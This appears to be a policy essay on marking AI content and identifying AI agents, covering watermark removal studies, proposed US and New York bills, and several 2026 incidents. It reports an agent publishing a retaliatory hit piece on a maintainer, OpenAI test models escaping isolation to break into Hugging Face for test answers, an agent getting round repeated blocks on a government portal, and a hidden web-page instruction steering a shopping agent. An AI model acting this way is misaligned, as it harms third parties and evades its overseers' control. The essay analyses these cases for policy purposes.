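People who want to deceive can remove many of these marks. Zhao, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, removed 93 to 99% of the watermarks made with one well-regarded scheme. Kassis and Hengartner (2025), in *UnMarker*, attacked newer designs that change the structure of a picture, cutting the best detection rate to 43%. Providers have since changed their systems, so these rates may no longer hold. But providers have to give the public a checking tool, which attackers can use to find out whether they have removed a mark.

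Forgery is worse for anyone who wants to use a mark to assign blame. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) removed and imitated text watermarks with an average success rate of over 80%, for less than $50. Someone could use an imitation to make an abusive message look like the work of a provider that had nothing to do with it, just as a false imprint could name a real printer. A forged mark on a genuine document could also persuade people that the document was fake.

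Signed metadata is much harder to forge than a watermark, because the forger needs the provider's secret key, but it is also easier to lose by accident. A court should therefore give a valid signature much more weight than a watermark, and conclude almost nothing from a missing signature.

### How many generators and platforms used marks

The available audits date from 2025, before the European and Californian duties began, so they show what companies did when most marking and labelling was voluntary. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice and Implications under the new EU AI Act* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marks in 19 (38%) and visible labels for deepfakes in nine (18%). The count gives a small website the same weight as a service with millions of users. Since the largest companies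 were more likely to use marks, the share of all AI pictures that carried one may have been higher than 38%.

Even marked pictures often reached readers without a label. *Tech platforms promised to label AI content. They're not delivering* (Alexios Mantzarlis, Indicator, 2025) reports that Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube labelled only about 30% of 516 test posts of AI-made images and videos. Kevin Schaul of The Washington Post (2025), in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps. Only one told users it wasn't real*, tested eight apps with a single video made with OpenAI's Sora. Only YouTube told users the video wasn't real, and they had to open its description to see the notice.

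One video is too small a sample to rank the platforms, but the results of the two tests are consistent. If 38% of pictures carried a mark and the platforms labelled 30% of those, a reader would see a label on about one AI picture in nine. This estimate is crude because the figures come from different samples, but it shows how few pictures end up labelled when labelling depends on two companies. It also suggests that California's platform duty may achieve more than its marking duty, since large companies had often added marks already and the platforms had failed to pass the information on.

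None of these audits checked for the provider's name or a content number. A regulator in China or California would need to test for those separately, since an audit could count a generator as "marked" even if nothing in the mark identifies the provider.

### Do labels change what people believe?

Labels can make people more sceptical of true statements as well as false ones. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports results from 4,976 people in the United States and Britain who were shown news headlines. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. Many participants had assumed that AI wrote the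 whole article without human supervision.

Labels seem to have less effect on how persuasive an argument is. Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some saw a label saying that AI had written it, some saw one saying that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds. That may be reasonable, since the quality of an argument doesn't depend on whether a machine wrote it.

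A video of an event is different, because it has no value as evidence if the event never happened. Yet Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, found in three experiments that people still relied on a fake video of someone admitting to wrongdoing after being warned that it was fake. Even some who believed the warning were influenced by the video. A label therefore only partly protects the victim of a deepfake, who may have more use for the name of whoever made it.

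Missing labels can mislead too. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear, Collins and colleagues, 2020) tested fact-checkers' warnings on news stories. When no stories carried warnings, participants were willing to share 29.8% of the false ones. When some false stories carried warnings, participants were willing to share 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the false stories without one. People apparently took the lack of a warning to mean that someone had checked the story.

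This experiment tested warnings about falsehood, and readers may infer less from a missing AI label. But they could make the same mistake wherever platforms label less than a third of AI content. A propagandist whose generator doesn't mark its output gains a little credibility each time an honest user's picture carries a label and theirs doesn't.

In the same research, the problem went away when the true stories carried a mark of verification. California will move in that direction from 2028, when makers of cameras and phones will have to let users embed a record of where a picture came from. The aim, according to a California Legislature analysis, is for recording devices to disclose that their content is "real". Honest photographers will benefit if they own a new device and leave the feature on. Someone who films a police officer on an old phone, or turns the feature off for fear of being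 traced, will have a genuine video that looks less trustworthy than it would have before.

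## Proposals and bills to identify AI agents

The marking laws in Europe, China and California apply to content. An agent that books a hotel or cancels a subscription may produce no picture or text to mark. Researchers and legislators have therefore proposed identifying the agent itself when it contacts a website or makes a transaction.

*IDs for AI Systems*, an early proposal by Chan, Kolt and colleagues, would give each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an ID linked to information about the system as a whole. Thousands of people may use the same model at once, so an ID for the model alone would not help an investigator find the person using it for fraud. Anyone dealing with an instance could look up details such as the system's safety certificates or whom to contact to shut it down. The researchers thought IDs were most worthwhile for systems that move money or contact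 people, and they expected some businesses to demand IDs even if no law required them.

The 2026 bills are less ambitious. They would identify companies or software rather than individual sessions, using methods that engineers have built or are still developing.

### One purchase by an agent

Suppose Ben asks a shopping agent to buy him walking boots for at most $150. A small company called BootFinder runs the agent, using a model from a larger provider. The agent finds a pair for $140 at a big online shop.

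When software requests a web page, it normally sends a user-agent string, a short line of text that names the program. BootFinder's might be "BootFinder/2.1", followed by the company's web address. The shop learns which software is visiting and perhaps who operates it, but nothing about Ben.

Nobody has to check the string, and a programmer can change it with one line of code. BootFinder could make its agent look like an ordinary Chrome browser, and a stranger could send requests under BootFinder's name. A printer's imprint had the same weakness, because the person it was supposed to identify wrote it. The shop can compare the visitor's IP address with a list BootFinder publishes, but this works badly if the agent runs on Ben's laptop or on rented servers many companies share.

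Signing requests cryptographically makes it much harder to send them under somebody else's name. BootFinder signs each request with a secret key, as an AI provider signs a picture's metadata, and publishes the matching public key on its website so that shops can check the signature. The signature covers details such as the shop's web address and an expiry time, so the check fails if someone copies the signature onto a request to another shop or uses it after it expires.

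The shop now has good evidence that someone with BootFinder's secret key sent the request. But someone could have stolen the key, and the signature identifies only a web domain, which anyone can register in minutes under an invented business name. The shop still knows nothing about Ben, and BootFinder's signature would be just as valid if he were paying with a stolen card.

Before charging Ben, the shop also needs to know that he allowed the purchase, which a delegation credential can show. Ben logs in to his account at the shop and approves one pair of boots, for at most $150, by Friday. The shop's login system then gives the agent a token, a signed digital pass to present at the checkout. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains that such a token can record both the person who gave permission and the agent using it. The shop checks the signature, price and date before selling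 the boots, and would refuse to sell the agent a pair for $160.

The token identifies Ben to the shop, though it may contain an account number instead of his name. That account could belong to someone whose password Ben stole. Ben might also deny having authorised the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) lists such denials among the threats to any identification system. Its design ties an agent's actions to a human through a time-limited delegation that the person can't easily disown later. This helps the shop if Ben is lying, but makes it harder for him to clear himself if someone stole his key.

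Even a genuine token does not show that the agent did what Ben wanted. A seller could hide instructions on a product page telling visiting agents to choose the most expensive boots. If the agent obeyed and bought a pair for $149, the purchase would pass every check. As Otsuka and colleagues point out, the same model can respond differently to identical inputs, so verifying an agent's identity can't guarantee how it will behave.

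BootFinder might also hand the payment over to a second agent, run by another company. That agent should receive a narrower permission, perhaps to pay this shop $140 but not to see Ben's previous orders. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of such handovers. The shop might therefore receive a valid credential from the payment agent but be unable to confirm that Ben gave the permission.

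### Unfinished standards

In 2024, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a general standard for signing web requests. In 2025, it set up a working group to adapt the method for bots and agents, and OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, began checking these signatures, and Amazon and Visa announced products that use the same approach.

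These are large companies that want websites to let legitimate agents in. Their announcements don't show what share of agent traffic is signed. A site that blocked all unsigned requests would also block nearly every human visitor, because ordinary browsers don't sign their requests.

Standards for delegation are further behind. OAuth, the system behind many "log in with" buttons, can handle Ben giving permission to one agent but not to a long chain of agents. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues rated only one of the standards they assessed as ready for production. That standard identifies a running program within a company's computer systems but doesn't determine what the program may do. An IETF draft that tries to cover more of an agent's lifecycle still had unfinished security sections.

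At the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, according to Flanagan, two working groups held a joint session on whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues had chosen the running copy two years earlier, but engineers had evidently not settled the question. The meeting also included an exploratory session on tracing what agents do and who authorised them.

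The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a concept paper on agent identity. Otsuka and colleagues found that it named five areas of work but gave no implementation instructions. NIST's AI standards centre also began an initiative on agents in February 2026.

Many organisations would struggle to identify their own agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents a separate identity, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If ten agents share a key and one empties an account, the logs may not show which one did it. A law requiring the organisation to name itself would still work in this case, but one requiring it to identify the agent responsible might not.

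### California's bot law of 2018

California had already passed a much simpler law in 2018. The law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. The operator can avoid liability by clearly disclosing that the bot is automated, and does not have to give a name. The law covers only automated accounts on websites and apps with at least ten million monthly visitors in the United States.

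An early version of the bill would have made platforms investigate accounts reported as bots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that anonymous speakers might have to reveal their identities to prove they were human. The legislature removed the provision. Even a labelling rule can therefore threaten anonymity if enforcing it requires checking people's identities.

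### The AI AGENT Act and its registry

U.S. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a federal registry in the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*. He released a draft in June and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The Senate record lists no cosponsors and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee.

The bill is mainly about competition. Sen. Mark Warner's office warned in *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026) that dominant platforms could shut out rival agents and steer customers to their own. The bill would let people use an agent on any platform with more than 50 million US customers, on the same terms as if they were using the platform themselves. The agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection and competition regulator, before the agent could use the platform's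 special interface.

The June draft defines a provider as anyone who operates or offers such an agent, including a person who runs one only for themselves. BootFinder would have to register, and so would Ben if he ran his own agent at home. The company that made the underlying model would not have to register unless it also operated or offered such agents. The registry would therefore usually identify the party closest to the agent's conduct, unlike the name on Rob Pike's email.

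The draft lets the FTC accept a provider's own declaration that it complies. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. Since the draft doesn't clearly require an agent to wait for the result, a provider might operate for six months on its declaration alone. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* presents registration as protection against apps like the one through which Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data. But the maker of a deceptive app could fill in the form as easily as an honest company, so this protection depends on how quickly and thoroughly the FTC or the certification body checks registrations.

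The U.S. Senate draft contains no clause requiring providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity, although CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reported that they would have to. The draft calls for requests to be "verifiable" and directs NIST to find or write standards for checking an agent's identity, its registration and the permission it has received. A shop could verify that the account holder had approved a purchase without learning who the account holder was. The draft would not require a list of every agent's user, though the FTC might demand a closer link between agents and users when it writes its rules.

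An agent would have to keep records of what it did and show them to its user on request, except for records the user had told it to delete. This would protect Ben from BootFinder, but it would do much less for a seller whom Ben had cheated, because Ben could have told the agent to delete the evidence. The British Act of 1799 did not let customers order a printer to destroy his records.

The draft would count a separate violation for each user affected when setting fines. If a faulty update made BootFinder's agent leak the data of 100,000 customers, the FTC would have to treat the leak as 100,000 violations. British printers faced a similar problem before 1811, although the FTC would be much freer to seek a smaller total than magistrates were then.

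The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine identifies a larger gap, which is that the bill does not deal with agents that control a user's browser and use a website as if they were that user. BootFinder could build its agent this way and never use the interface that requires registration. The firm adds that the bill leaves open who bears the loss when an agent with valid credentials does something its user never authorised.

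The bill would also do little for people who receive messages from agents. It is designed to let an agent show platforms that it has permission to act, but it doesn't require the agent to tell anyone else who operates it, so Pike would have learned nothing more about Sage.

### The bills against stealth bots

Two days after Warner introduced his bill, Representative Laurel Lee of Florida introduced the *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), H.R. 9915, with Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis. Lee's bill would not create a registry or guarantee anyone access. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

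Lee's text of 17 July defines a stealth bot as one that uses a website "without prior disclosure of its identity and purpose". Its two examples are failing to provide a valid and accurate user-agent string, and failing to disclose what the bot is for and how it will use the page's content. The text would ban deploying such a bot in a way reasonably likely to burden the technical or commercial operation of a website. A separate clause would ban intentionally disguising a bot as a human user in connection with generative AI.

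The bill does not define "identity." It does not expressly require the name of a company or a person, so the string "BootFinder/2.1" might be enough even if nobody could find out who BootFinder was. The FTC could not clarify this with detailed rules, because the bill would give it no power to issue any.

The definition of a bot is also very broad. It covers any software that accesses a website, and lists "client" and "user agent" as examples. Engineers use both terms for ordinary web browsers, which don't announce why someone is reading a page. The requirement of a likely burden would protect most people, but a website's owner could argue that the business suffers whenever an agent compares prices without looking at the advertisements. Researchers testing whether a shop charges some customers more would have a particular problem, since announcing the test would let the shop change its prices.

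The maximum penalty would be $53,000 per violation, and the bill does not specify whether each page request is a separate violation. If each one is, an operator whose agent loaded 300 pages while looking for boots could face up to $15.9 million in penalties. The FTC could sue for these penalties, and state attorneys general could seek court orders and compensation. Websites would have no right to sue under the bill, so they could not profit from mistakes as Britain's common informers did.

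In June, New York's legislature passed a narrower measure, the New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026). It would protect only news sources with at least a thousand monthly users in the state that also meet several other tests. Any crawler (a program that fetches web pages), including an AI agent, would have to disclose what it might use the content for. Its user-agent string would have to name the software, the version and "the company behind such software product".

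That wording could lead publishers to the wrong party. If someone uses a common crawling program to copy a newspaper's archive, the company behind the software is its developer, not the person copying the articles. Even with an accurate string, the newspaper could end up complaining to a company that had nothing to do with the copying, much as people blamed Anthropic for Pike's email.

The News/Media Alliance, a trade group, reports in *First in the Nation Legislation* that bots overwhelm local newspapers and broadcasters with millions of visits a day. Under the legislation, the state attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation. Publishers could also obtain subpoenas requiring internet service providers to identify anonymous bot operators, according to Government Technology.

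The text would require a court clerk to issue the subpoena when a publisher asked for one. It contains nothing like the *Dendrite* test for requests to unmask anonymous writers. If a critic ran a small program that caught a newspaper quietly rewriting its articles, the newspaper could ask for the critic's name by alleging a violation, and no judge would normally have to consider whether the program had done any harm.

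The Senate approved the bill by 60 votes to 1, and it was the last bill the Assembly passed on 5 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites*. It needed Governor Kathy Hochul's approval, and the law firm Clark Hill (2026) expected her to wait until after the November election and perhaps negotiate changes. She had not signed it by early August, according to the report relayed in Fernandez's *New York passes a Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026).

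On 20 November Hochul vetoed another AI bill, which would have made generative AI services warn users about inaccurate answers. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she thought it might violate free speech protections because it also covered artistic work. That objection is weaker against the crawler bill, which requires one computer to send technical information to another and adds no text to anyone's essay or film. The subpoenas raise a more serious free speech problem.

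| | California, 2018 | AI AGENT Act, June draft | Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | New York crawler bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | The person dealing with the bot | The FTC and large platforms | The website | The news site |
| What they learn | That it is a bot | The provider, and that the user gave permission | The bot's "identity" and purpose | The software, its company and its purpose |
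| Must it name the user? | No | Only if the user runs the agent | Not expressly | No |
| Progress | In force since July 2019 | Introduced in July 2026 | Introduced in July 2026 | Passed the legislature in June 2026 |

The two federal bills will lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

### The argument for tying every action to a human

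In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want a much more comprehensive system than any of these bills would create. To illustrate the problem, they imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company acknowledges the agent that approved the change.

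Arbel and colleagues argue that no one can decide whether to punish a human in such a case without knowing which person was best able to control the agent. They use the term "thin" identity for connecting each AI's actions to a human, and compare it to the rules that make banks verify their customers to detect money laundering. They see the proposal in *IDs for AI Systems* as one possible way to make this connection.

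They don't think this will be enough, because agents already make many decisions that no human reviews. They think the law should also be able to deter an agent directly by taking away money or computing power that it needs for its goals. That requires what they call "thick" identity, which would let a court tell one agent from another even when agents copy themselves, merge or disappear.

They propose the "A-corp", a company that AIs run and identifiable humans own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would have to carry a digital certificate, which the AI in charge could share with others in a limited form. Anyone harmed could trace the certificate to the company and its owners. The authors expect the AIs in charge to guard the company's certificate and money carefully, because an AI with different goals could waste them. A-corps that failed to do this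 would run out of resources, and the ones that survived would be those whose AIs worked towards consistent goals.

The case for thin identity is strong where someone can refuse to deal with an agent. A shop or bank can decline an order or payment that has no certificate. An agent that breaks into a network doesn't need anyone's consent, so it has no reason to present a certificate. Arbel and colleagues write that without the certificate, the law treats an A-corp as having done nothing. Taken literally, that would mean no company is responsible for the intrusion in their own story.

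The ownership rule is also open to evasion, because an A-corp could have an owner in name only, just as newspapers once had nominal signatories. To prevent this, the law would also have to test who paid for the computing power and received the profits. Thick identity is even more speculative, because it depends on AIs responding to the loss of resources as predicted and on competition removing badly run A-corps before they do much harm.

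### Privacy, cost and exclusion

Any of these systems could reveal more about users than its designers intended. Flanagan worries that when services exchange information to establish trust in an agent, they could use it to link one person's activities across many sites. If BootFinder used the same number for Ben at a shoe shop, a pharmacy and a recruitment agency, the three could compare their records. BootFinder could prevent this by using a different number at each site, but it would still hold the complete list. The AI AGENT Act would forbid BootFinder from using Ben's data for advertising or profiling, but a thief or an investigator might still obtain the data.

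Even a string that names only the software can reveal private information about the user. Flanagan mentions people who need an agent to navigate websites because of a disability. If the string names a product made for blind people, the operator of every website the agent visits can guess that the user is blind. Requiring the agent to disclose a "specific" purpose could reveal more.

The cost to small developers would vary widely. Adding a company's name to a user-agent string costs almost nothing, and signing requests mostly requires competent programming and careful protection of a key. The AI AGENT Act would add legal duties and periodic assessments for providers that chose certification. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified provider would be presumed to comply with the law. Larger companies could pay for certification more easily, and platforms or customers might come to expect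 it.

A registry may also help large platforms keep competitors out. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes how agents could help people find better deals and avoid "dark patterns", web designs that manipulate customers. A platform that profits from those designs has a reason to call such an agent a security risk. If websites rely on private lists of approved signatures instead, the companies that run the lists will have similar power to exclude agents and no duty to admit any.

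Warner's draft bill tries to limit this power. Platforms would have to offer fair terms, keep any fees in proportion to their costs and report each security-related refusal to the FTC. A rejected provider would have a set period, provisionally fourteen days, to fix the problem, and could appeal to the FTC. This would protect providers better than an unregulated market does, but a platform could still keep an agent out while its provider made the changes, and the draft sets no deadline for deciding appeals. If a platform blocked BootFinder in November, the company could win its appeal and still miss the Christmas shopping season.

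## Four incidents in which AI agents did not identify themselves

Ben and BootFinder are invented, but Amazon has been in court since November 2025 over a real shopping agent that would not identify itself. Three other incidents followed in 2026. An agent attacked a volunteer programmer's reputation in February, and OpenAI's own agents broke into an Australian government website in June and another company's systems in July. In each case, there is enough evidence about who knew what, and when, to estimate what requiring identification would have changed.

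### Amazon and the agent that shops as its user

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser, Comet, with a built-in agent called the Assistant. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court's description of how the agent works. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. Amazon therefore sees what looks like a customer using an ordinary browser, logged in to the customer's own account.

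Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves, for example in a user-agent string, and bar them from the parts of the site that need a login, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Before the release of Perplexity's Comet browser, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to adopt a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's AI assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law, complaining that it couldn't tell Comet's activity from a person's.

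Perplexity argued, in effect, that there was nothing to disclose. It told the appeals court on 1 April 2026 that an agent directed to shop on Amazon acts no differently from a person who visits the site with a web browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

The courts disagreed about this. On 9 March a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which barred the Assistant from customers' accounts while the case continued. The judge reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access and that its customers' permission made no difference (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) summarises the ruling). By 2 April the injunction was on hold, and on 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled it. The appeals judges held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers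 with the Assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that they sent the case back to the district court. Amazon told Engadget that it was still confident in its case and was considering its next steps (*Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*).

The August ruling interprets the word "access" in two hacking laws at an early stage of the case, and the judges noted the limits of their holding, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026). The ruling doesn't settle whether agents must identify themselves. Congress could still require a label on agents' traffic, as the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act might.

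Amazon could identify the responsible party immediately. It knew before the launch that Perplexity made the agent, and it knew who the customers were because they were logged in. The only thing it didn't know was which visits the Assistant had made. Amazon could have learned that only from a label on each request, and it would have learned nothing new from a public name or a registry of providers.

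Amazon wanted Perplexity's agent to identify itself so that it could enforce a ban. Perplexity would have lost access to the largest online shop in the United States if it had used an honest user-agent string. A labelling duty with no right of access would have let Amazon decide whether its customers could use another company's agent. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the appeals court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

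Amazon has legitimate uses for the label. If a customer says that the Assistant ordered the wrong item, Amazon can't check whether an agent placed the order, and a label would help resolve the dispute. The label would also help Amazon investigate the privacy weaknesses it says Comet creates. Amazon would keep both benefits even if a rule barred it from using the label to turn customers away.

### An attack on a volunteer programmer

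Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Shortly before 12 February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun offered the project a small speed improvement through GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Willison (2026) thought the code was clearly AI-generated, and noticed that the account's profile had the crustacean emoji associated with OpenClaw, a program for running agents. Shambaugh rejected the code.

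The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. It had searched his past contributions and used them to portray him as a hypocrite, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. It then kept working on GitHub, and nobody claimed responsibility for it.

Shambaugh could tell he was dealing with a machine, so a visible label would have added little, but he had no person to complain to. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he attributed the hit piece to "an AI agent of unknown ownership".

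In mid-February the operator came forward anonymously. The Decoder reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without human help. The operator apologised to Shambaugh but denied commissioning the post or reading it before publication. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a summary of Shambaugh's account, says the agent ran on a schedule with minimal supervision and used models from several providers.

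Shambaugh had an explanation within days, but no name and no way to check the story. There was some reason to doubt it, because 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* points out that people had posted much of the supposedly independent activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents. If the operator told the agent what to write, this was an ordinary anonymous attack made with a new tool. If the operator really hadn't read the post, the excuse is the one Gerland heard from German newspaper editors, and he feared that accepting it would reward the people who supervised least.

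### What could the hosting services have checked?

The operator dealt with GitHub, the model providers and the blog's host. Such services usually have an email address and a log of IP addresses for each account, and those that charge also have payment details. GitHub could in principle require more, such as a confirmed phone number or an identity document. If a service had a reliable record of this kind, Shambaugh could have asked a court to order it to name the operator. Under a test like *Dendrite*, he would have had to show which statements were false and harmful.

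It is harder to say whose identity GitHub should have checked. An account run by an agent can look just like one run by a person. To be sure of recording every agent's operator, GitHub would have to verify all its users, including programmers with good reasons to hide their names. South Korea's websites verified their commenters, with serious drawbacks and no clear benefit.

A narrower rule would require anyone who runs an automated account to declare it and give the host a verified contact. The host could then suspend accounts that look automated and have no contact on file. That would probably have worked on crabby-rathbun, since Willison recognised signs of automation in its profile, but a more careful operator would omit signs such as the emoji.

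Matplotlib's volunteers can't do this checking. People download the software about 130 million times a month, according to Shambaugh's first post, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, and strangers regularly offer changes to it. Tracing the operator through the models wasn't easy either, because several providers were involved. Each might have held only part of the agent's activity, and Shambaugh would first have had to learn which companies to ask. An agent identifier on the blog post or the GitHub account could have led him to the right record.

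GitHub could have stopped the agent by suspending its account, and the blog's host could have taken down the post, without either knowing the operator's name. Shambaugh would have needed the name only to hold someone responsible, or to stop the same person from starting again with a new account.

The operator's claim to anonymity is fairly weak. If the story is true, the operator, much like Sage with the email to Rob Pike, chose none of the words, so naming the operator would not reveal their opinion of matplotlib or its maintainer. But the incident made many people angry, and printing the operator's name under the post could have exposed them to harassment out of proportion to the offence. A private record would have given Shambaugh a remedy without that risk.

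### An intrusion with no known author

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had accessed some of its internal data and several credentials. It described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Within hours, its staff had used AI to reconstruct what happened from more than 17,000 recorded events, but they still didn't know which model the system had used. They suspected either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. The company reported the intrusion to the police.

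Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it. The company had turned off some of their usual safeguards to test how well they could exploit security flaws. It had tried to isolate them from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. One of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so no outsider could have recognised its behaviour.

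The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack at around the time of the announcement, evidently without suspecting its own models. On 19 July it found signs of trouble in its own systems, linked them to the security tests and began to cancel stolen credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some as well. OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident only when Hugging Face replied that it had already done so.

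The developer thus learned that its agents were responsible eleven days after the intrusion began and a week after it ended. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI. OpenAI's statement says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI also acknowledges that Hugging Face had begun containing the intrusion before the two teams spoke.

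An agent identifier would almost certainly not have shortened those eleven days. OpenAI had no reason to give its agents a credential for identifying themselves to other companies' websites, because it didn't intend them to reach any. Once the agents got out, they used stolen credentials and other people's accounts. Even if the law had required OpenAI to label all traffic leaving its network with its name, the label might have been lost when the agents relayed their activity through someone else's account.

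Both companies' logs were needed to explain the intrusion, because Hugging Face's recorded what the intruder had done and OpenAI's could be used to identify it. If OpenAI had been watching its tests closely enough to notice the escape on the first day, it could have warned Hugging Face while the intrusion was still under way. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the incident would raise questions about liability and disclosure standards.

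Other victims depended even more on OpenAI to disclose what had happened. On 28 July it revealed that the agents had used four accounts at four other services during the same incident, and a few more during other tests. It said it was notifying the services. Hugging Face had the staff and tools to catch the intrusion itself, but the owner of a single account may never notice that an agent has used it.

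### Eighty-three days before an email

An earlier incident took much longer to come to light. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said at his *Press conference* (2026) in New York that the agent was repeatedly blocked, found a way around the blocks and read both public and non-public files. He had no evidence that it had accessed anyone's personal information.

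Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament in November.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
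| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the national cyber security centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has learned of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed billions of past agent runs. It then waited four weeks to tell the agency, and did so by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. The email, which reported a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and evidence, went unread for a day and a half. Albanese objected to both the delay and the way OpenAI had delivered the news. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

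An identifier would have been more likely to help here than at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had deliberately sent this agent to do research online and could have signed its ordinary requests. An administrator who saw a visitor repeatedly trying to get past a block could then have called OpenAI in June. But OpenAI would have had to add the signature somewhere the agent couldn't remove it, and somebody would have had to look at the portal's logs. The government heard about the breach from OpenAI's email, so there is little reason to think anyone at the agency would have been looking.

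### Which of them would a duty reach?

A labelling law would reach Perplexity most easily. The company sells Comet under its own name, has lawyers and money, and wants people to use Comet on as many sites as possible. If the law clearly required a label, Perplexity would probably add one, because a penalty for each request could quickly exceed what the agent earns. Yet Perplexity was also the party that nobody had trouble identifying. British printers complained in 1811 that the imprint law mostly burdened tradesmen with known shops, and a labelling law for agents could easily burden mostly companies that are already known.

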